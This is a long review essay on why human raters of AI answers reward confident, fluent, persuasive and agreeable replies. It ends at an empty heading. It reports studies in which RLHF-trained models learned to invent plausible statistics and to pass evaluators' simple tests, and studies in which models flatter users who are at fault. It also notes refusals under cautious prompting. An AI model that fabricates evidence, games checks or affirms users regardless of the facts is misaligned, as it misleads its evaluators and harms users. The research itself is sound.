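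In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that when such an adviser gives stocks a 70 per cent chance of rising, about 70 per cent of them do. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme figures. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also made an adviser seem more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, seem to have made more correct predictions. The preference looks like inference, though distortion may have contributed if confidence made the adviser's record look better than it was.

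Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found a limit to this preference. Their participants, also college students, judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

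This comes close to a warning test. The confident witness's mistake, on a point unrelated to the accident, showed that this witness could sound sure and be wrong. If participants had simply enjoyed the confident manner, learning this should not have reversed their judgement. But the mistake did more than warn them that confidence was uninformative. That warning alone should have led them to find the two witnesses equally credible, and they rated the confident one as less credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy.

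Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe how reputational penalties keep confidence informative. Listeners are more likely to believe a speaker who sounds sure, but a confident error damages the speaker's reputation more than a hesitant one. Ignorant speakers make more errors, so sounding confident harms their reputations more, much as a long tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

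*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) measured how much credibility advisers gain by sounding sure when they are right, and how much they lose when they are wrong. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser, who was either about 95 or about 30 per cent sure. For the first five photographs the adviser was always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the adviser's credibility out of 5. Sure advisers scored higher than unsure ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

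Sounding sure therefore added 0.33 points to the rating of an adviser who was right and subtracted 0.61 from the rating of one who was wrong. If the same amounts applied to an adviser who was sometimes right, sounding sure would raise the rating only above about 65 per cent accuracy. In a second experiment, the participants who received no feedback rated the sure advisers 0.34 points higher, and accuracy made no difference, so there was no such threshold.

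The groups with feedback amount to a known-quality test, because they could see how accurate each adviser was. If people liked confidence itself, it should have raised these groups' ratings of both accurate and inaccurate advisers. Averaged over the two kinds of adviser, confidence had no significant effect on the ratings in either experiment, although annoyance at overconfident errors could have hidden a weak liking.

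Another group in the second experiment could trade one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win for feedback before each of five photographs. They did so 1.58 times on average when the adviser sounded unsure and 0.63 times when the adviser sounded sure. The adviser's confidence thus made people less likely to get the feedback that would have shown it was unjustified. Raters face a similar choice when they decide whether to look up a planet's distance.

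### What annotators miss in assertive text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this preference using model outputs. Models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to answer assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not, while other answers had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

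The crowdworkers missed factual errors in every style, but most often in assertive answers. The error rate they reported was about 5 percentage points too low for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error, and they acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased.

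Inference can explain the missed factual errors. A reader who takes an assured tone as a sign of knowledge expects fewer mistakes and may not look for them, like the participants who did not buy feedback. Inference explains less well why crowdworkers also overlooked repetition in assertive answers, since knowing a subject doesn't stop a writer from repeating a phrase. A halo effect, in which a generally good impression distorts judgments of specific qualities, fits this better, though careless reading could also be the cause. Another of the study's results also suggests a halo effect. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in an answer when it was shown with a question it was not written for, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question.

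Crowdworkers gave assertive answers an average quality rating of 3.84, ordinary ones 3.75 and cautious ones 2.95, so they penalised caution much more than they rewarded assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

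### Whether a model's wording matches its accuracy

Trusting confident wording would do little harm if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether they do in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include an expression such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in each answer. In English, 11 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 19 per cent of its answers overall, so strong wording was some indication that an answer was right. For the larger of the two Llama models, the figures were 36 and 33 per cent, so strong wording did not indicate that an answer was more likely to be right.

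The researchers then tested how people respond to such wording. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with only the first words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded replies 65 per cent of the time. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain openings such as "The answer is". This finding agrees with the lopsided quality ratings in the earlier study and suggests that readers mainly react against signs of doubt. It also means that a model can gain trust without emphatic wording.

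Differences between languages suggest that people treat confident wording as evidence that an answer is right, rather than just liking how it sounds. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt, and participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. German speakers use strong expressions more freely, and participants relied on those expressions less in German than in English. People who just liked an assured tone would have little reason to adjust for the language. However, participants relied more on every kind of expression in Japanese, so the habit of hedging cannot explain the whole difference.

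More recent models still leave out much of what they could convey about their own reliability. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in a game where a person describes a puzzle piece and the model has to find it. As the descriptions went from very detailed to vague, the models' error rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent. The models also reported more uncertainty when the researchers asked for it separately, but they asked the person for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of turns, depending on the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) improved the calibration of five open models, including Gemma 4, by up to 58 per cent by rewriting their hedges, so the original wording had matched their accuracy less well than it could have.

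### Learning to discount a machine's confidence

People can learn to correct for an overconfident machine if they find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. In each of 50 rounds, they judged whether the guess was correct and then received feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could not work out the answer themselves and had to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

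Li and Steyvers describe a participant's belief with the equation

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where *c* is the confidence the AI reports and *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is correct. The number *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents how strongly its stated confidence affects the estimate. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between *v* and the outcome. The researchers estimated average starting values of 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, at which a report of 60 per cent confidence suggests a 71 per cent chance of being correct.

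One group had an overconfident AI that was wrong about 99 times in 100 when it reported 60 per cent confidence. These participants accepted 62 per cent of its wrong guesses in the first ten trials and 19 per cent in the last ten, while their overall accuracy rose from 55 to 87 per cent. Learning was harder for another group, whose AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. Over the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of that group were right no more than 60 per cent of the time.

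These figures probably overstate how easily people could learn to interpret a real model's confidence. The AI's confidence was so informative that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97 per cent of its guesses correctly, far more than they could from the wording of the 2024 models. The participants also got immediate feedback and a bonus for each correct judgement, which raters seldom get.

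Raters may be misled by a model's confidence because they treat it as a sign that the answer is right, which works better with people than with models, or because they simply enjoy assured prose. In the experiments with photographs and dots, people who got feedback largely stopped being misled, which favours the first explanation. But both experiments showed confidence as a percentage, which gives readers little to enjoy, so they only weakly test whether readers like an assured tone.

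Research on individual differences gives mixed support to the idea that people infer expertise from confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. This makes sense if they treat confidence as evidence of expertise but consider how much anyone could know. Yet Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

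The origin test is also inconclusive. Four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* showed that children aged five and six judge informants by their confidence as well as their accuracy but, unlike adults, do not consider how well the two match. A preference that appears so early might be a receiver bias, but children could also have learned it, since by that age they have heard many confident adults who turned out to be right.

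### When raters are right to mark down a hedge

Raters may be partly right to prefer confident answers, because hedged answers are often less useful. When Hosking and colleagues told one model to be cautious and asked it for a sloe gin recipe, it offered directions for ordinary gin and suggested a recipe website. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other error. This difference in usefulness could explain some of the low quality ratings for cautious answers. It does not explain why crowdworkers missed so many factual errors, which the researchers compared after excluding refusals.

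How much a hedge helps depends on whether the hedged answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which eight are right. The user gains 1 point by relying on a right answer, loses 1 point by relying on a wrong one, and gains only half a point by looking the answer up, because that takes time. Relying on all ten gains 6 points. If the user looks up every hedged answer, the gain is 9 when the model hedges only the two wrong answers, an expected 5.8 when it hedges two at random, and 5 when it hedges all ten. A rater who marks down random or blanket hedging is therefore judging usefulness correctly.

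Poelitz and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. They showed 210 participants recorded turns from the puzzle game and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With only the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78 per cent of its wrong choices and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge on turns where they knew the choice was wrong. Participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong choices and still accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones. When the researchers instead placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The study measured acceptance, so it does not show how raters would have scored the messages.

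A rater who sees a single pair of answers cannot tell how well a model places its hedges across many answers, but can still judge the hedge in that pair if they know whether the answer is right. The version without the hedge is usually more useful when the answer is right, and the hedged version is better when it is wrong. Sah and colleagues' participants made this distinction when they had feedback, but rewarded confidence regardless of accuracy when they had none. A rater who does not look up the planets' distances also lacks feedback, and would probably give "certainly" as much credit before "Venus" as before "Mercury".

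## Fluent and persuasive answers that are wrong

Most people have heard that Venus is the Earth's nearest neighbour, and few have heard the same of Mercury, so the wrong answer about the planets may have been easier to take in than the right one, regardless of its length or tone. Psychologists call the felt ease of taking something in *processing fluency*. Schwarz (2023) explains that people find things more beautiful when those things are easy to perceive, and are more likely to accept statements that are easy to process. Both effects can occur even when the ease has an incidental cause.

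### How ease raises belief and liking

Showing people a statement twice makes it easier for them to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which 71 students judged whether 120 statements were true. Half were, but the statements were too difficult for the students to tell which. The students had seen 60 of the statements half an hour earlier, and they judged 58.7 per cent of these to be true, significantly more than half. Psychologists call the tendency to judge repeated statements as true the *truth effect*.

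Some of the effect comes from memory, because people who remember encountering a statement before may treat that as confirmation. But the effect also appears when they don't recognise the statement. In an experiment by Begg and colleagues, participants learned that one of two speakers made only false statements. They later judged that speaker's statements true more often than new statements.

Other things that make a statement easy to process can have a similar effect. Reber and Unkelbach cite studies in which people more often believed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text stood out strongly from its background, and judged a saying more accurate when it rhymed. These effects are less well established than the effect of repetition. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, compare an average effect of 0.49 standard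 deviations for repetition with 0.13 in a well-known study of contrast. A language model's answer is usually easy to read because it is orderly and coherent. These experiments did not vary order or coherence, so applying their results to raters involves some guesswork.

Ease of processing also affects how much people like something. *Processing Bias* cites studies in which people preferred circles that stood out from the background and melodies they had already heard, at least for the first few repetitions. People also found instructions more pleasant to read, and were more willing to follow them, when the type contrasted strongly with the page.

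### Whether ease is a valid cue

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are right to treat ease as a sign of truth, provided that most of the statements they meet are true. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}.$$

If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the right-hand side reduces to *P*(true), the share of true statements among those a person has met. Call this share *p*, and let *j* be the share of fluent statements that the person judges true. The person is then right with probability

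$$pj + (1-p)(1-j) = 0.5 + 2(p-0.5)(j-0.5).$$

If *p* is 0.9 and *j* is 0.6, close to the figure in the experiment, the person is right 58 per cent of the time. Relying on ease helps when *p* is above one half and hurts when it is below.

Reber and Unkelbach have no direct measurement of *p*, but they give reasons to think it is high. Speakers mostly say what they believe. Also, a question such as how tall the Great Pyramid is has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so people should hear the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

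This argument justifies believing familiar statements more than unfamiliar ones, but it gives less support to a rater who uses fluency to choose between two answers. Fluency helps that rater only if the correct answer is the more fluent one, and the calculation assumes that true and false statements are equally fluent. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and writes everything equally smoothly, a rater who accepts every answer will usually be right, but smoothness will not help the rater find the errors.

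Coherence is a better reason to treat ease of reading as a cue that an answer is right. Reber and Unkelbach point out that if a set of statements is incoherent, at least one of them must be false, and they cite experiments in which people processed coherent groups of words more easily than incoherent ones. An answer that contradicts itself should therefore be harder to read and more likely to be wrong. The cue remains valid only as long as wrong answers tend to be less coherent than right ones.

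### Belief in statements people know to be false

Several studies have found that repetition affects even people who know the answer, which suggests that ease is not only a substitute for missing knowledge. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) examines two models that Fazio and colleagues proposed in 2015 to explain this effect. In both, *K* is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* is the probability that they rely on ease and answer "true", and *G* is the probability that they guess "true" when they do neither.

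In one model, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, they may rely on ease without searching. The probabilities of judging a false statement true are

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\big[F + (1-F)G\big], \qquad P_{\text{ease first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G.$$

Suppose people retrieve the right answer 80 per cent of the time, answer "true" half the time when they guess, and repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2. In both models, belief in a true statement rises from 90 to 92 per cent. Belief in a false one, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", rises from 10 to 12 per cent if people consult their knowledge first, but from 10 to 28 per cent if they rely on ease first. In the second case, repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

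Fazio and colleagues' results fitted the model in which ease comes first. Schmidt and Heck ran three further experiments and also found that repetition made people worse at telling true statements from false ones. But they could not rule out the other model if people know different amounts about true and false statements. They also caution that *F* may include familiarity or recognition as well as ease.

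The earlier table is based on the assumption that raters always use the information they have, whether they are making an inference or their judgment is distorted. People who judge first by how easy an answer is to process sometimes don't use what they know. This looks like distortion, but raters would give the same answers if they made a hasty inference before consulting memory. Researchers running a known-quality test should therefore show raters the information about quality while they are rating and check that they use it.

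### Learning to read ease the other way

Unkelbach (2007) proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people believe fluent statements because they have learned that statements that are easy to process are usually true. If so, they should be able to learn the opposite. Participants first judged statements that were easy to judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and received feedback. For one group, the true statements always appeared in pale, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. When these participants later judged difficult statements without feedback, they more often believed the hard-to-read ones.

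In another of Unkelbach's experiments, people who had learned this lesson from colour applied it to repetition and judged new statements truer than repeated ones. This suggests they had learned something about ease itself, not just a rule about pale text. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, likewise concluded that the gain in fluency from repetition is automatic, but people's interpretation of it is not.

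*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports the same view. As its title indicates, repetition can make a claim seem more likely to be true, but also more likely to be fake. If ease simply gave people a good feeling about a claim, repetition should have made it seem less fake. People appear to interpret ease differently depending on what they are judging.

These findings suggest that a warning should weaken the effect of fluency. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told participants about the truth effect and asked them to prevent it. The effect became smaller, though some participants may only have been complying with the request.

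Silva and colleagues found a limit to such relearning. They trained 25 students to associate repetition with falsehood and 20 to associate strong colours with falsehood. Afterwards the colour group judged 46 per cent of the strongly coloured statements true and 51 per cent of the pale ones, in line with the training. The repetition group still judged more of the repeated statements true than the new ones, 62 per cent against 54 per cent.

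In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained students on colour alone and then varied colour and repetition together. Students who had learned that strong colours meant a statement was false applied this to new colours but not to repetition. They judged 74 per cent of repeated statements true and 57 per cent of new ones. This gap was larger than it was among students who had learned the usual association between strong colours and truth.

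Warning raters about fluent answers might therefore not change their ratings, even if they treat ease as evidence. One session may not undo an association people have learned over a lifetime, and a warning about one source of ease may not affect their response to another. A rater who has learned to distrust neat formatting might still trust a claim because it is familiar. Researchers would need to identify the source of the ease and give feedback over many answers before taking a persistent effect as a sign of distortion or liking.

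### Ease as a receiver bias

In *Processing Bias*, the biologists Julien Renoult and Tamra Mendelson connect this research to mate choice. Processing information uses energy, and activity in the human visual system alone accounts for 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of what the body uses at rest. They suggest that animals feel pleasure when processing goes well because the feeling helps them decide whether to keep looking, change their approach or stop. But animals, including people, usually don't notice where the pleasure comes from, so they attribute it to whatever they are looking at. A male with an easily processed pattern then becomes more attractive, even if the pattern is unrelated to his quality.

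In the same way, a rater who enjoys how easy an answer is to follow may attribute that enjoyment to the answer's quality. The review mentions judgements of truth only briefly and does not settle what they imply for the honesty of animal signals.

Renoult and Mendelson also discuss an indicator explanation, in which ease is pleasant because it shows that something is familiar and therefore less likely to be harmful. They cite an experiment on symmetry, which makes objects easier to recognise. Newly hatched chicks preferred asymmetrical shapes. Those that foraged for themselves came to prefer symmetrical ones, but those that researchers fed by hand did not. They take this as evidence that the preference comes from skill in handling food rather than from an inborn attraction to healthy mates. The experiment also shows that a preference for shapes that are easy to recognise can depend on experience,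 as Unkelbach's account of truth would lead us to expect.

Renoult and Mendelson propose identifying a processing bias by checking whether the preference persists when ease no longer brings a reward, or whether a preference for easily processed things is harder to reverse through training. The students' persistent belief in repeated statements resembles the second result. Silva and colleagues instead attribute it to a long-standing learned association that is usually correct. Resistance to retraining is therefore weak evidence of a receiver bias unless researchers know what the person or animal has already learned.

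### When training produced more convincing errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing, using small models that are now several generations old. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge whether the model's answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students could run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

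The researchers trained one reading policy with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the results before and after training, in per cent.

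| Training | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. When the task-specific reward model was used in training, their judgments were less accurate than guessing. Carelessness does not explain this decline in accuracy. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote more varied tests.

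In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. This fits the indicator explanation, because consistency and supporting figures are reasonable signs of a correct answer, and the trained model had learned to produce both without being right.

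The programs misled people in a different way, by being harder to read, so fluency cannot explain the evaluators' mistakes. The trained model split its code into fewer functions, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program. The evaluators inferred that a program was correct if it passed their tests, and the trained model had learned to pass such tests.

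### The dispute over the experiment

Researchers who later examined the code argued that flaws in the set-up had produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the training software shortened the passages, and by their estimate about 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. Training therefore rewarded the policy for being persuasive and gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

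The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. The policy's accuracy rose to about 70 per cent instead of staying near 50 per cent, the level of guessing. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed low but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or its prompts. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not have people judge the new answers.

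The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They said that training software commonly shortens text, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. Both sides accept that training on human ratings can encourage models to mislead people.

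The corrected run makes the study weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces persuasive errors. A policy that has the information it needs may gain more reward by being right. The evaluators' results are less affected because the evaluators had the passage, which the reward model lacked. They had three minutes and a financial incentive to be accurate, and they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

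### What people say they value

Raters who care enough about accuracy might resist such answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared people's stated priorities with their ratings. In late 2023, 1,396 people in 35 countries said how much they valued various attributes of AI responses, then rated responses to their own prompts from 1 to 100. The study analysed 29,347 of these ratings. On average, participants scored the importance of factual and informative responses at 89 out of 100.

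Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. The survey had not asked about length. People who said an attribute mattered more to them did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. For being factual and informative, that feature was the density of numbers and capitalised words.

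Participants did, however, favour models that other participants perceived as strong on the attributes they themselves valued. So people may report their priorities honestly but judge answers by how factual or helpful they seem. Participants also tended to perceive longer responses as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and capitalised words made almost no difference. Nobody checked the facts in these responses, so the longer ones may really have been more informative. But a rater who puts accuracy first will still reward a wrong answer that seems accurate, and asking them to value accuracy more will not help.

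### Inference, distortion and more reading time

The evidence favours inference over distortion for persuasive arguments and, less clearly, for ease of processing. Evaluators accepted wrong answers because of consistent reasoning, apparent evidence and passed tests, which usually accompany correct answers. In the experiments on ease, people could learn to treat contrast as a sign of falsehood, and repetition could make a claim seem either more true or more fake. A general good feeling from fluent text would not explain either result. But repetition also affects belief in statements that people know to be false, and one session of training did not reverse its effect, so some distortion probably remains. Liking may matter more when raters say which answer they prefer than when they judge whether a statement is true.

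More reading time should help when raters have what they need to find the error. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had the passage and no time limit, so careful readers could answer the questions correctly. With more than three minutes, an evaluator could search the passage for a quoted statistic and find that it wasn't there.

Extra time helps less when the rater has no source to check or doesn't know what to test. The programming evaluators used more than nine of their ten minutes on average and still missed errors that their tests didn't cover. More time also doesn't guarantee that people will use what they already know. A rater who spends ten more minutes rereading the answer about Venus, without looking up the distances, may only become more familiar with it and find it easier to believe.

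## Agreement and flattery

If someone who asks which planet is closest to Earth already believes it is Venus, that wrong answer also appeals to them because it agrees with them. Sycophancy has so far meant agreeing with a false claim like this. A reply can also affirm the person, by approving of what they did or how they see themselves. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the claim but affirms the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this *social sycophancy*. Social sycophancy is harder to check than a claim about planets, because nobody can look up whether a user was right to miss a friend's wedding.

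### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters prefer agreement, using 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

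The researchers also prepared two replies to each of 266 common misconceptions. One corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user and was unusually persuasive, because it was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the correction 45 per cent of the time.

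These crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a reply that agreed with the user did not necessarily flatter the crowdworkers, although some may have shared the mistaken belief. Mostly, they resemble the evaluators who accepted persuasive arguments for wrong answers about a passage. Their choices are better explained by their inferring that the reply was correct than by their liking it.

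Agreement is often the right response, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. In checks, the model's judgements matched people's about 92 per cent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

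| Users' claims | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the claim was valid, as they should. In Chatbot Arena, they favoured it most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging replies to their own messages, whereas the Anthropic crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. If people like being affirmed, that would produce this difference, but the datasets also differ in their questions and responses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

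### Affirming what people did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the datasets. That dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the community had decided that all of these writers had. The models affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of the posts. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature.

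Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how affirmation affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum, without knowing the community's verdict. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the person's actions. In the third, 800 participants talked for eight turns with an affirming or a critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

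| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
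| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect also appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

Participants may have felt more in the right partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who hears only points in their favour can reasonably conclude that they were right. The higher ratings are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect a liking for affirmation, a dislike of criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they had found that people often read neutral replies as affirming.

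### Style, source and objectivity

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts varied whether the replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and it did not change the effect of affirmation on either. This suggests that participants were not just responding to a friendly tone. It does not show whether they took approval as evidence that they were right or enjoyed it for its own sake, because both are possible whatever the tone.

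In the other experiment, participants read identical replies but were told that they came from either a person or an AI. They rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted their source more, yet affirmation affected their judgement of the dispute about equally in both cases. If they had treated affirmation as evidence, it should have affected them less when they trusted the source less. The result looks more like an effect of liking, although an experiment with 801 participants could have missed a small difference.

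Another result from the same experiment favours inference. Affirmation made participants feel more right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were stronger in those who saw the adviser as more objective. People who treat approval as evidence should respond this way, since an impartial judge's approval is better evidence than a friend's. But the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed, so participants may have called it objective because they found its approval convincing. Many did describe affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views.

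None of the three experiments was a warning test or a known-quality test, because participants did not learn that the reply was flattering or that others had judged them to be at fault.

### A warning above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 participants, who all talked to the same affirming version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no banner above the chat. Another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, and it had no detectable effect. Two other groups read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". One of these groups also read that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

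Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants felt just as understood and cared for. Their sense of being in the right fell by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which was not significant, and their willingness to repair the conflict hardly changed.

These results are only weak evidence for liking or distortion. A warning that slightly lowers trust should only slightly lower influence, even among people who treat approval as evidence. Participants may also have accepted that the chatbot could flatter people but still thought it was being fair to them. The confidence intervals also allow for a fall in felt rightness of up to 0.20 standard deviations. In the earlier live-chat experiment, affirmation raised felt rightness by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with criticism, judging from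 the reported confidence interval, so the warnings could have removed as much as a third of the effect.

People's ratings of the reply matter most for training. The longer warning lowered rated quality by 0.14 standard deviations, while affirmation had raised it by about 0.33, by the same rough conversion. The warning may therefore have removed about two-fifths of affirmation's advantage in ratings, as we would expect if at least part of that advantage came from raters taking affirmation as a sign of quality. Participants may also have marked the chatbot down because they thought the researchers expected it.

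More specific warnings may work better than a banner about what a chatbot may do, because they give people more reason to suspect a particular reply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposed the manipulative tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive. Seeing the tactics significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted and made them much less likely to believe the agent was acting in good faith.

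### How much a warning should help

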